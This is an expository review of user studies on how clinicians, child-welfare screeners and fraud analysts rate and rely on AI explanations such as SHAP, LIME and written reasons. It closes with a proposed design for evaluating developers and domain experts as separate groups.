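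Researchers can recognise either group's mistakes only if they know the correct answer independently. Kaur and colleagues knew the spike at 38 was false because they had put it there, and Ehsan and colleagues knew that no robot was more capable than the others because all three followed the same recorded moves. The UK workshops had no such check on what people said about the charts, so the data scientists' opinion that the charts were simple does not show that they understood them.

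## How domain experts rate different kinds of explanation

Most studies of what domain experts think of explanations include no developers. These studies show which explanations experts prefer and how much the experts agree with one another, but they cannot show directly that experts and developers differ.

For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians from the intensive care and emergency departments of a children's hospital in Toronto. The clinicians imagined getting an unexpected alert, such as a warning that a patient was about to have a cardiac arrest. They saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their own decisions to patients and colleagues. They wanted to know how certain the model was and which facts about the patient had produced the alert, so they could compare those facts with their own judgement. They would accept a less accurate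 model if it was clear why it was less accurate. But the researchers had chosen clinicians who already knew something about machine learning. The tools were also hypothetical, so the clinicians could only say what they expected to find useful, whereas later studies showed people actual displays.

### The same advice in three versions

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. For each written case, they made a decision, saw advice from a decision support system and decided again. The advice was a result alone, a result with SHAP, or a result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. Each version had six cases, and the researchers varied the order of the versions.

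They measured acceptance as the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves from their first answer towards the advice:

(second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. If a surgeon plans to order 2 units of blood, sees a recommendation of 6 and changes the order to 5, the weight is 3/4.

| Average score (higher is better, except that acceptance can be too high) | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
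|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance (weight of advice) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

SHAP alone averaged better than the bare result on all four measures, so these clinicians evidently found it somewhat useful. They also did not find the versions with more explanation needlessly complex. Their low satisfaction with the bare result means little, because that version included no explanation to rate.

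The clinical explanation did best, but the clinicians always saw it together with SHAP, so its advantage could come from its medical content, its wording, or the extra information to read. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) gives a reason to suspect the wording, because it found that format often mattered more than content. It compared SHAP with a simpler method of scoring inputs, in experiments with members of the public and medical students. The simpler method seemed to improve comprehension and trust more than SHAP did, but once the researchers took format into account, it beat a SHAP chart only when it was presented as text.

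Higher acceptance also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because the formula gives the same score whether the advice is right or wrong. If the invented patient needed only 2 units, the surgeon's weight of 0.75 would mean three unnecessary units of blood.

Higher ratings for an explanation did not always come with greater acceptance of the advice. Among the 20 participants from surgical departments, average satisfaction rose from 18.0 with the bare result to 31.0 with the clinical explanation, and trust rose from 25.1 to 30.9. Their acceptance rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be chance. The 14 participants from emergency departments reported similar gains in trust and satisfaction, but their acceptance almost doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. The questionnaires alone would not have revealed this difference, though the groups are small and the surgeons may have had good reasons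 to keep to their first answers.

### Why SHAP won in Pavia and not in Zurich

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Five specialists in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine each reviewed the cases of ten real COVID-19 patients, along with a model's prediction of whether each patient would be admitted to hospital or cared for at home. A SHAP display listed the patient's characteristics in order of importance. AraucanaXAI fitted a small decision tree around the case, which the clinicians could read as a series of if-then rules. The third method was a Bayesian network, a model that represents how facts affect one another's probabilities and needs no separate explanation method. The clinicians rated how easy each one was to understand and how much it helped them decide, then chose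 the most suitable.

SHAP was the favourite, and Bergomi and colleagues attribute this to its simplicity. Two clinicians thought aloud as they worked. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP display and more than 30 seconds on each tree. They often skipped the Bayesian network, which had the lowest ratings.

The infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while the emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts doctors in the department use for quick decisions. But each specialty had only five people, so one doctor's choices could account for up to 20 percentage points, and the 28-point gap may reflect the tastes of one or two people.

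By contrast, an attending physician in Zurich had dismissed a heat map of Shapley values but not a bar chart of them. The Pavia display was more like the bar chart. It showed one patient at one moment, and most of its inputs, such as age and breathing difficulty, were obviously relevant to COVID-19. The Pavia clinicians had also watched a video on how to read each method.

The clinicians also had different tasks. A clinician in Pavia had to pick one of three explanations, and could pick SHAP even if it wasn't worth the time it took to read, while the physician in Zurich was judging whether the display was needed at all.

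A German study supports the idea that format and preparation matter. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and another internist about a planned warning system for heart failure. The model used seven laboratory values that all of them interpreted routinely, and the interviewers briefly introduced each explanation. Twelve of the 15 ranked a SHAP bar chart first. Several were unsure at first what its labels and units meant, and one said they did not know what a SHAP value was, but a short explanation cleared this up.

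Counterfactuals came second on average. They appeared as a table of three scenarios, which six participants at first mistook for successive measurements. Some thought the scenarios could help them plan treatment. Others thought this could be dangerous, because one scenario lowered the risk by raising haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. A cardiologist worried that someone might give an unnecessary transfusion as a result. The same cardiologist said the sodium level in another scenario was incompatible with life.

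Participants ranked Anchors, a method that states a rule sufficient for the prediction, last overall. The rule they saw included only two laboratory values and covered any risk from 67% to 100%. Ten participants found it too simple or of little relevance, and one complained that it contained nothing new. Yet ten also liked that the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical reasoning. Participants seem to have wanted an explanation that matched what they knew but had enough detail to add something to it. Two participants ranked Anchors first, and others suggested that it might suit a general practitioner or a discharge letter.

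These results seem to conflict with *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review by Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026) of 16 studies in which hospital staff gave their views on systems they had seen or used. Four of the studies reported that staff had trouble understanding SHAP plots or values, and in one of them clinicians complained of "too many dots in the plot". But one of the four was the Zurich study, and the review's search ended in June 2024, before the Pavia and German studies appeared. Clinicians may well struggle with SHAP when they meet a crowded plot without preparation, but find it easy when someone has shown them how to read a short bar chart. No study here tested this by giving clinicians the same chart with and without an introduction.

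Staff in nine of the reviewed studies wanted explanations mainly to check the output, and in eight they wanted information they could act on. Some asked to see only the factors that treatment could change, which excludes a history of high blood pressure. Van Dort and colleagues point out that most of the models and explanations were not designed to guide action. An explanation that clinicians rated as more useful could therefore also be more dangerous, as the German cardiologist's worry about transfusions suggests.

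### Written reasons and similar patients

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, of whom 25 were nurses. A model read the notes written when patients entered intensive care and predicted whether they would die in hospital. For each prediction the clinicians could see one of four explanations:

- words highlighted by LIME
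- words highlighted according to the network's attention weights, which govern how much it draws on each word
- the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome
- written reasons for and against the prediction

Fifteen clinicians preferred the written reasons and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody ranked the attention highlights first, and 21 people complained that the highlights picked out irrelevant words such as "of" and "with".

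GPT-4, a separate language model, wrote the reasons. It received the patient's note and the predicted outcome and had to give the three best reasons on each side, so it could write a sensible account of why the patient might die without any information about how the first model had reached its prediction. Fifteen clinicians described the reasons as accurate, but they could judge only whether the reasons were plausible. The attention highlights came from the model that made the prediction, though that does not guarantee that they were faithful. A developer who saw the model drawing on "of" and "with" might have learned something about it, but the clinicians found these highlights distracting.

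The clinicians' liking for text also has limits. One said that highlighting saves time and that written reasons would suit a setting where there is more time. Staff in two of the studies reviewed by Van Dort and colleagues preferred tables or graphs to paragraphs. In the experiment on blood products, clinicians saw the clinical explanation along with a chart, so they did not have to choose between them.

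Explanations that show similar patients drew the most mixed reactions. Hou and Wang's clinicians liked them least for use in practice, but found them better than either kind of highlighting for building trust. In 2019, the clinicians in Toronto could see the value of similar cases for working out a diagnosis, but not for intensive care or emergency work, where time is short. They also warned that two patients with the same outcome may have reached it in very different ways.

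In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, Anjara, Janik and colleagues (2023) showed ten oncologists at a hospital in Madrid a model's estimates of the risk that a patient's lung cancer would return. To explain each estimate, the display included two or three earlier patients who had influenced it. The model's developers considered this enough to show how the model worked, but seven of the ten oncologists said that the explanation confused or misled them.

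Several oncologists thought that the system had calculated the risk from the few patients on the screen. One asked whether it had compared the patient with those two or with a larger group, and said that two would be far too few. The model had learned from more than 1,000 patients, so the objection rested on a misunderstanding of how it worked. Its developers knew this and could read the examples as a small selection. The oncologists had only a one-minute introduction, which deliberately left out how the model worked, and the on-screen note about the larger group did not make its role clear to them.

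This is one of the few cases with a record of both developers' and experts' judgements of the same explanation. The comparison is loose, because Anjara and colleagues mention the developers' opinion only in passing and did not test it. A better introduction would also not have resolved some of the oncologists' complaints. One rejected a comparison between two patients who had undergone different treatment and surgery, and another found "cardiopathy" (heart disease) too vague, because it could mean anything from a serious illness to a well-controlled irregular heartbeat.

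### When two explanations disagree

Different explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they would think of such differences. The participants looked at a prototype that warned of a patient's decline up to eight hours ahead and used two methods to list three main factors for each alert. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. For another patient, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

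The disagreement did not trouble the participants much. They would examine the patient either way, and one doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. Six participants put more trust in accurate predictions than in accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because finding the cause was the staff's job.

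This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to walk to a bedside. But if two explanations point to different vital signs, a developer still doesn't know why the model raised the alarm, and acting on the wrong explanation could mean fixing the wrong part of the system. The study included no developers, so it did not test this contrast, which is inferred from the two groups' tasks.

Rahman and colleagues also used only correct alerts. An explanation matters more when the alert is false, since it may be the only sign that the model is wrong. If one method attributed a false alert to a plausible cause and the other to a faulty reading, staff would have good reason to care which explanation they saw. Participants said that too many false alarms would destroy their trust, and that an explanation that didn't fit the patient's condition would make them less certain.

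In the Pavia study, clinicians reviewed 100 predictions with explanations and agreed with 86 of them. Half of the predictions did not match what had happened to the patient, so the clinicians must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, even though they knew that some would be wrong. Many of the wrong cases were probably borderline, and the clinicians saw no predictions without explanations, so the explanations may not be why they accepted the wrong ones. But the high ratings for SHAP came from clinicians who missed most of the model's errors.

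### Child-welfare screeners

Outside medicine, *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who screen reports of possible child abuse and decide which to investigate. A model with 461 inputs gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The researchers built five displays to accompany the score and tested them with 13 of the screeners. They concluded that the most useful display showed how much each factor in the case contributed to the score, a feature attribution like the SHAP charts in Pavia.

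The screeners had no training in data science and were not used to reading charts, so this result is stronger evidence for feature attribution than the German cardiologists' approval. It is probably largely due to how the screeners already worked. A team spends five to ten minutes on a case, much of it listing facts that raise or lower the risk to the child and weighing them against each other. The display sorted the model's reasons in nearly the same way. The emergency doctor in Pavia liked the decision tree for a similar reason, although it looked quite different from the screeners' display.

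However, Zytek and colleagues had already chosen factor contributions as the most promising technique before they built the tool, so the other displays may not have had an equal chance. The score also predicts removal from home, while screeners have to judge whether a child is in danger now. Removal depends partly on what the authorities do later, so a clear list of reasons for expecting it could still be a poor guide to current danger.

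### Is "domain expert" one group?

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany who dealt with lung cancer patients at risk of cachexia, a wasting syndrome that can be fatal. A tool under development was meant to detect cachexia early from PET/CT scans, which combine images of the body's structure and activity. Seven clinicians considered an explanation essential, often because they would have to tell patients why they needed treatment. The interviewers then showed them a SHAP display for an imaginary patient. The top factors in the display were measurements of particular muscles, organs and areas of fat.

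Only one clinician did not recognise the factors at all, but several knew them only as names of body parts. Ten said the display would not let them judge whether the tool was right. The two who said it would were specialists in nuclear medicine, who work with such scans. Oncologists and palliative care doctors, who would have to explain the result to the patient, could not use the explanation for that purpose. One nuclear medicine specialist expected other doctors to read only the conclusion of a report, so the specialists' understanding might not reach them.

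The developers in effect decided which doctors could use the explanation when they chose the model's inputs. If the model had relied on weight loss and appetite, the oncologists might have been able to check its SHAP chart easily. The interviewers asked for more than a rating. If they had asked only whether the factors were familiar, seven clear yeses and five partial ones would have looked like a success.

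The effect of seniority is less consistent. Two of the Australian participants thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did, and Van Dort and colleagues found similar views about which doctors benefit from such systems. In the experiment on blood products, however, explanations made a larger difference to senior doctors. The 11 faculty members gave the result without an explanation a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.51 for the 43 residents, who were still training as specialists. With SHAP and the clinical explanation, both groups gave it a weight of 0.73. The senior doctors may have needed more persuading. Residents made up two-thirds of the participants, so the overall averages mainly describe doctors in training.

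People with the same job can still disagree about explanations. In Pavia, two clinicians independently rated the explanations for each patient, and no pair reached moderate agreement on any method. Bergomi and colleagues take this as a sign that individuals judge explanations differently, but each pair combined an emergency doctor with an infectious-disease specialist, so the disagreement could equally come from their specialties. The German results are better evidence of individual differences, because nearly all the participants worked in cardiology and two of them still ranked first the method that ten others ranked last.

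Domain experts are therefore only loosely a single group. Most of those in these studies wanted to check a prediction against what they knew about the case, and few wanted to study the model for its own sake. Which explanation lets them check a prediction depends on whether they know the inputs, how they already reason about such cases and how long they have. Small panels cannot represent that variety. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP charts average scores between 3.60 and 4.60, which the researchers rightly treat as only preliminary. Comparisons with developers need the same caution. If the cachexia researchers had compared a few developers with three nuclear medicine specialists, they might have found little difference, but with three oncologists they might have found a large one.

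## Experiments that measure decisions instead of opinions

It is unclear whether SHAP made the clinicians in Pavia more or less likely to accept the model's errors. To find out, researchers would have to compare decisions made with an explained prediction against decisions made with the prediction alone. Some studies, including the UK pilot, don't test the prediction alone. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 doctors made forecasts for lung cancer patients, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP charts. Their accuracy on one question rose from 57% to 65%, but the predictions alone might have produced the same gain.

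### Estimating the age of a fetus

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a model's estimate from the effect of its explanation. Nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of a fetus from images of its head. They judged 65 images unaided, then again at least a day later with the model's estimate, and a third time with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that the model had found similar, with heat maps marking the matching regions. For example, an estimate of about 30 weeks would be explained by the image's similarity to an earlier scan of a 30-week fetus.

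Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimates, and to 14.3 with the explanations. The second drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6). It could also be due to practice, because the explanations always came last. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so on average participants would have done better to copy its estimates.

With explanations, six participants improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates. Their agreement with the model fell from 97% of images to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. Another participant went from 49% agreement to 98% and improved by 7.1 days. For these two, the explanations seem to have mattered mainly because they changed how often the participants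 followed a model that was usually more accurate than they were. With a poor model, the effects might have been reversed. But a third participant also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the model on only 37% of images, so persuasion cannot explain every improvement.

The weight of advice does not distinguish good advice from bad, so Nicolson and colleagues added a measure of appropriate reliance, based on whether the participant's unaided estimate or the model's was closer to the truth.

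| | Model was closer to the truth | Model was not closer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Participant did not move towards it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a fetus is 140 days old and the model estimates 150. If a sonographer first estimated 160, she should move towards the model's estimate, and staying at 160 would be under-reliance. If she first estimated 143, moving to 146 would be over-reliance. The measure is based on whether moving was justified, which can differ from whether it helped. For example, if she first estimated 149 and the model estimated 130, moving to 140 would make her exactly right. This would still count as over-reliance, because the model's error of 10 days was larger than her initial error of 9.

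By this measure, Nicolson and colleagues found appropriate reliance in 65.8% of cases with estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that was not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, although the usual worry is that explanations make doctors too trusting.

Explanations have sometimes improved experts' decisions. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 did no better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* also tested explanations based on the features dermatologists look for, which increased clinicians' confidence and their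 trust in the system but not their accuracy.

### Arrows on X-rays

Sonographers normally measure the head and look up the age on a growth chart, so none of Nicolson and colleagues' participants had trained to judge age by eye. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors who had specialist training in a task with doctors who had little. The researchers gave 106 radiologists and 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine chest X-rays with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area that supported the diagnosis.

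With the arrows, the internal and emergency doctors were 5.7 percentage points more accurate (p = 0.042) and the radiologists 3.4 points more accurate (p = 0.120). Only the first gain was statistically significant, but the gains differ by just 2.3 points, and the published analysis did not test whether the arrows' effect differed between the two groups. The radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right about nine times in ten.

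All the advice in this experiment was correct, and a diagnosis counted as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. Anything that made doctors more likely to agree would therefore have raised their score, even an arrow that marked nothing relevant. A radiologist had placed the arrows, so they could not show how an AI had reached its answer. The internal and emergency doctors also rated advice with arrows more highly, but this doesn't show that their ratings were a good guide to what helped them. People who find advice more convincing will probably both rate it higher and agree with it more often, and in this experiment agreeing always raised the score. In an earlier study, Gaube and colleagues had found that physicians often failed to reject wrong advice.

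### Skin diagnosis by physicians and lay people

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, included wrong AI advice and recruited many more participants. They randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. One showed only the model's prediction and its confidence, and the others added a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a separate model that can process images, wrote the written explanations to support whatever the diagnostic model had predicted. In half of the conditions, participants gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and in the other half they saw the suggestion first.

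The 623 lay participants decided whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. For every participant, the AI was right about ten images and wrong about two. According to the preprint, average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each display.

| Display | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
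|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department at Columbia, DBMI, gives the same two figures, rounded, for the written explanations in the version that Nature Medicine published in August 2026.

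Compared with the bare prediction, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. It helped overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a worse AI, the explanation would do more harm than good once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. This calculation treats all errors as equal, although missing a melanoma is far more dangerous than worrying about a harmless mole. Most of the lay participants' improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

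The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Most images showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis (a common form of eczema). Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about a third of the time with it. The prediction alone raised their accuracy most, by 25.8 percentage points, and the written explanation raised it least, by 17.7, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.268). When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any display.

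Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians from wrong AI suggestions. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. The physicians were right about only one image in nine, so they had very few correct answers that a wrong suggestion could turn into an error, while lay people had many more. The lay participants also chose between two answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion was right, but a physician who rejected one still had to find the correct disease among hundreds.

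For this reason, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images where the AI was right. But the label also fits someone who recognizes every wrong suggestion and still cannot name the disease. Physicians may have been labeled deferential less often because they were better at diagnosis, not only because they were better at resisting advice.

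The physicians' caution also lowered their accuracy. The AI was right about 79% of the time, while the physicians included the correct diagnosis only about 60% of the time, even counting all three of their diagnoses. They would have done much better by typing the AI's suggestion first.

Seeing the AI's suggestion first made no clear difference to final accuracy in either group. But among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the suggestion came first. Because the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, that difference is only about four people.

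The written explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was close to zero (0.08) without the AI and 0.49 with written explanations. A doctor who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, so an explanation might improve care without improving her own accuracy, although the study did not include referrals.

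Lay people do not always follow a wrong explanation. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people who had misread a radiology report sometimes switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong AI prediction. The explanation apparently made them reconsider their answer.

Some health professionals also benefit from explanations. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki et al., 2022) found that explanations helped with ambiguous cases, taught less experienced staff more about the field and reduced automation bias. But for a substantial group of participants, explanations took extra effort, increased over-reliance and encouraged confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what you already believe. A doctor who suspects a heart attack might see a tall bar for angina, take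 it as confirmation and stop looking for another cause. If she and the model have made the same mistake, a plausible explanation makes it harder to catch. The explanations also did little to help participants understand the model's limitations, which is one of the main reasons for providing them.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Outside medicine, two experiments tested explanations on the same three professional analysts, who review orders at a large online retailer. A model scores each order's fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk orders and rejects high-risk ones, and the analysts decide most of those in between.

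The first experiment, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), gave the analysts the order data alone, then added the model's score, and finally added explanations. Each explanation listed the six inputs that most affected the score, according to one of three feature attribution methods: SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, which is designed for decision trees. The analysts' accuracy fell sharply when they saw the score and recovered somewhat when they also saw the explanations. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and got a different result.

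| What the analysts saw | First: accuracy | First: time | Second: accuracy | Second: revenue lost | Second: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 s |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 s |
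| With random inputs | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| With irrelevant inputs | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

In the second experiment, the score improved accuracy and saved time. The explanations did not significantly change accuracy or lost revenue, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. Explanations that listed random inputs, or irrelevant ones such as the seconds in an order's time stamp, led to much the same decisions as the real explanations.

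One change was the share of fraudulent orders. Jesus and colleagues had selected orders so that half were fraudulent, whereas in practice about 15% of reviewed orders were. Analysts who expect fraud to be rare will approve most orders, and in the first experiment they would have been wrong about half the time by doing so. Their low accuracy may therefore have been due more to the sample than to the score.

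Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, because the retailer's mistakes do not all cost the same. They estimated that a legitimate $100 order is worth $400, including the customer's later purchases. Blocking it costs $80 on average, since the customer may pay another way and will probably return. Letting through a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, which allows for penalties and for the further fraud it may attract. If v is the value of an order, the share of revenue lost is

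(sum of 0.8v over blocked legitimate orders + sum of 3v over missed frauds) / (sum of 4v over all legitimate orders)

An analyst can be more accurate and still lose more revenue. In an invented batch of 100 orders of $100 each, 15 are fraudulent and the possible earnings are $34,000. An analyst who blocks ten legitimate orders and misses five frauds is 85% accurate and loses $2,300, or 6.8% of the possible earnings. One who blocks two legitimate orders and misses ten frauds is 88% accurate but loses $3,160, or 9.3%. Approving everything is 85% accurate, which is higher than the real analysts' accuracy in any condition, but loses 13.2%. In the second experiment, analysts using LIME had the highest accuracy and also lost the most revenue, although neither difference from the score alone was significant.

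The analysts could now refer a suspicious order to a senior colleague, as they do at work. The researchers counted every referral as a correct decision that took ten extra minutes. With the score, referrals fell from 5.9% of orders to 2.2%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds the score saved.

The second experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. Explanations may not have provided much benefit in the earlier experiment either. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe that gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not significant compared with the score alone. The later result also does not prove that explanations are harmless. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations. With only about 75 frauds in each condition, this drop could be due to chance,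 but it would be costly if it were real. The analysts also did not get their usual feedback on their decisions, which might have taught them to use the explanations better.

### Ratings and results

The fraud analysts said they were more confident with explanations, but their decisions were no better. They reported being sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME. Yet the share of orders they referred to a senior colleague did not fall, as it should have if they had really been more certain. They also rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower than the real ones. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but this ability made no measurable difference to their decisions.

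The analysts' preferences were no better as a guide. In the first experiment, they rated TreeInterpreter the most useful, and LIME was the least popular. Their decisions with TreeInterpreter were the least accurate of the three methods, though not significantly so, and the fastest, which may be why they liked it. In the second experiment, the same three analysts rated LIME highest for the quality of its information. The questions had changed, and ratings tended to rise as the experiment went on, so their preferences may not have changed.

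The skin study allows a similar test, using grades that three dermatologists gave every explanation for correctness and informativeness. Written explanations were the least helpful display for physicians, whether the dermatologists had graded them high or low. When the AI was right, written explanations helped lay people more than heat maps and similar images did, and this advantage was clearest for explanations with low grades. High grades therefore did not identify the explanations that would help either group.

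Among the ten clinicians who estimated fetal age, by contrast, those who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve (a correlation of −0.74 between agreement and the change in error). They gave this opinion after using the explanations on 65 images, so they had some experience to judge from. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age or years of practice, predicted who would benefit. Nicolson and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment on prescribing by Nagendran and others, in which doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much it influenced them. Ratings may be more informative when people have used an explanation repeatedly, but a sample of ten is too small to rely on.

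A domain expert's rating does not show whether an explanation improves decisions, even when the expert is the person deciding. A developer's rating cannot show this either, and developers have less to judge from because they do not make the clinician's or analyst's decision. When the two groups disagree about a chart, siding with the experts is no substitute for testing whether it improves decisions. The test is still needed when they agree, because both groups may be wrong.

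### Developers' decisions

The two fraud experiments and the studies of skin, X-rays and fetal age did not measure developers' decisions alongside end users'. Kaur and colleagues counted the faults data scientists found, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted the students who noticed the snow, but neither experiment included end users. All these experiments used different models, explanations and tasks, so combining their results cannot show whether an explanation helps one group more than the other.

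An explanation that doesn't help a fraud analyst might still help an engineer. In the first fraud experiment, LIME used only 34 of the model's 111 inputs, and one input appeared in about 90% of its explanations. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this repetition is why the analysts liked LIME least, since a reason given for almost every order does little to distinguish one order from another. But an engineer would have good reason to investigate why one input appeared so often, and whether the fault lay in the model or in LIME.

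Developers cannot rely on end users to find such faults. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* describes an experiment in which clinicians struggled to recognise a biased model even when the explanations showed that it used irrelevant information. To learn whether developers would do better, researchers would have to give both groups the same faulty model.

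## How to design an evaluation with separate groups

Researchers learn little about how developers and clinicians differ if they show both groups the same explanations but average all the answers. In a hypothetical study, both groups see a model's predictions with a SHAP chart and with a short clinical text, and rate each format out of 5.

| Average rating | SHAP chart | Clinical text |
|---|---|---|
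| Clinicians | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Developers | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Everyone, if 80% are developers | 4.04 | 3.64 |
| Everyone, if 60% are developers | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Everyone, if 80% are clinicians | 3.26 | 4.06 |

The chart scores 0.40 points higher than the text when 80% of the participants are developers, and the text scores 0.80 points higher when 80% are clinicians. With 60% developers the formats score the same, and the researchers might conclude that format makes no difference, although each group clearly prefers one. The pooled result depends on whom the researchers recruit, and clinicians can be much harder to recruit than AI experts, as the Dutch interviewers found.

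The interaction effect is the clinicians' gain from the text minus the developers' gain:

(4.2 − 3.0) − (3.5 − 4.3) = 1.2 − (−0.8) = 2.0 points

This figure does not depend on the mix of participants. It also stays the same if developers rate everything half a point higher, because that raises both of their averages equally. But it would also be 2.0 if clinicians preferred the text by 2.2 points and developers preferred it by 0.2, and then both groups would choose the text. Researchers therefore need to report each group's preference alongside the interaction.

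### Setting up the study

Each group needs its own task, because an explanation is useful only for a particular purpose. With the invented hospital model, which predicts deterioration from a severity grade and a white-cell count, clinicians could decide which patients need an urgent review, while developers decide whether the model needs repair. Both groups would see the same patients, predictions and charts. For some patients, the researchers would use a version of the model with a planted fault, such as treating every missing white-cell count as high, so that they know which predictions are wrong and why.

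| | Clinicians | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Choose the patients who need an urgent review | Decide whether the model needs repair, and where |
| Own outcome | Correct decisions, over-reliance and under-reliance | Faults found, and false alarms where there is no fault |
| Shared outcomes | Predicting the model's score for an altered patient; rating usefulness | The same |

False alarms matter because a developer who called every chart suspicious would find every fault.

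The separate outcomes show whether the chart helps each group with its own work. Researchers can't use them to test for an interaction effect, where the chart helps one group more than the other, because faults found and correct decisions are in different units. That test needs a measure that both groups share. Asking participants to predict scores is better than asking them for a rating, because it tests what they have understood.

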